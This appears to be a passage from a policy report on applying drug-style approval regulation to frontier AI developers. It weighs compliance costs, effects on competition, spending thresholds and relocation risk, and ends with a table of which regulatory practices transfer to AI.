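The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that FDA-style rules could help large companies. A clinical trial with several stages can cost tens of millions of dollars, which few small companies can afford. This may reduce competition and raise prices.

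A quality system alone is much cheaper. In a study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up for high-risk AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The higher set-up cost would be 11 per cent of a start-up's annual budget of €3 million, but only 0.03 per cent of a budget of €1 billion. Fixed costs therefore favour large companies, but they are a weak argument against requiring quality systems from frontier developers. The estimate is for the EU's high-risk AI systems, though, and a frontier developer would probably need a more elaborate quality system.

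Testing and delay could cost far more than documentation. Carpenter and Ezell say that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments a company must do before the regulator decides. A six-week delay could also lose Larkfield its largest customer to a competitor. The delay may still benefit society if it prevents an attack, but Larkfield would bear the cost and others would get most of the benefit, so the company is unlikely to choose the right length of delay on its own.

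The AI Now Institute argues that flexible rules can address some complaints about expense. The FDA varies what counts as proof of safety and effectiveness, so an AI regulator could ask for more evidence about a model that can work unattended for hours than about one that only summarises documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute would consider lighter rules for small companies with fewer users. But the number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a single criminal with a sufficiently capable model could do enormous harm.

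A spending threshold such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year would exempt almost all start-ups. Companies might try to stay below it by dividing their research among subsidiaries, but American banking and labour law already has tests for when to treat connected companies as one. A more serious weakness is that if dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop, many small companies could build dangerous models without reaching the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

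Concentration also helps the regulator, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may be feasible only when there are few companies to watch. A rule that drove out small developers would make oversight easier but give the remaining companies more market power, so governments shouldn't treat a shrinking industry as a sign that the rule is working.

Some critics also fear that strict rules would drive development abroad. That did not happen with drug regulation. European countries once had weaker standards than the United States, but they moved towards the American ones. But AI companies may find it easier to relocate than drug companies, because they can offer a model over the internet from almost anywhere.

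### Which rules transfer

| Rule or practice | How well it transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change control | Readily | Developers can identify each software version exactly and repeat many tests automatically. |
| Decision records | Readily | A company can record evidence, objections and reasons whatever it makes. |
| Named responsibilities and independent challenge | Readily | AI developers face the same conflict between launching quickly and reporting problems. |
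| Corrective and preventive action | Readily | Developers can trace many failures to missing tests, access controls or reviews, even when they can't fully explain a model. |
| Validation for an intended use | With adaptation | A general-purpose model has too many uses, so developers must test for particular harms. |
| Periodic review | With adaptation | Models change too often for a yearly review, so changes and new evidence must also trigger one. |
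| Validation before internal use | With adaptation | Banks already do this, but AI developers must count harm to outsiders as well as their own losses. |
| Comparing predictions with outcomes | With adaptation | This works for common failures and near misses, but there are too few catastrophes to test a forecast. |
| Inspection and outside audit | With adaptation | There is good evidence for independent checks in other fields, but AI has few qualified inspectors, and they need secure access to secrets. |
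| Approval based on large trials | Not yet | Regulators have no agreed measures of catastrophic risk, and attackers do not behave like a random sample of patients. |
| A good safety record as proof of low risk | No | Even thirty years of combined experience without a catastrophe would leave room for a high yearly risk. |
| Oversight that begins only when a product is close to sale | No | A developer can cause harm with a model it never sells, and a thief can steal one before release. |
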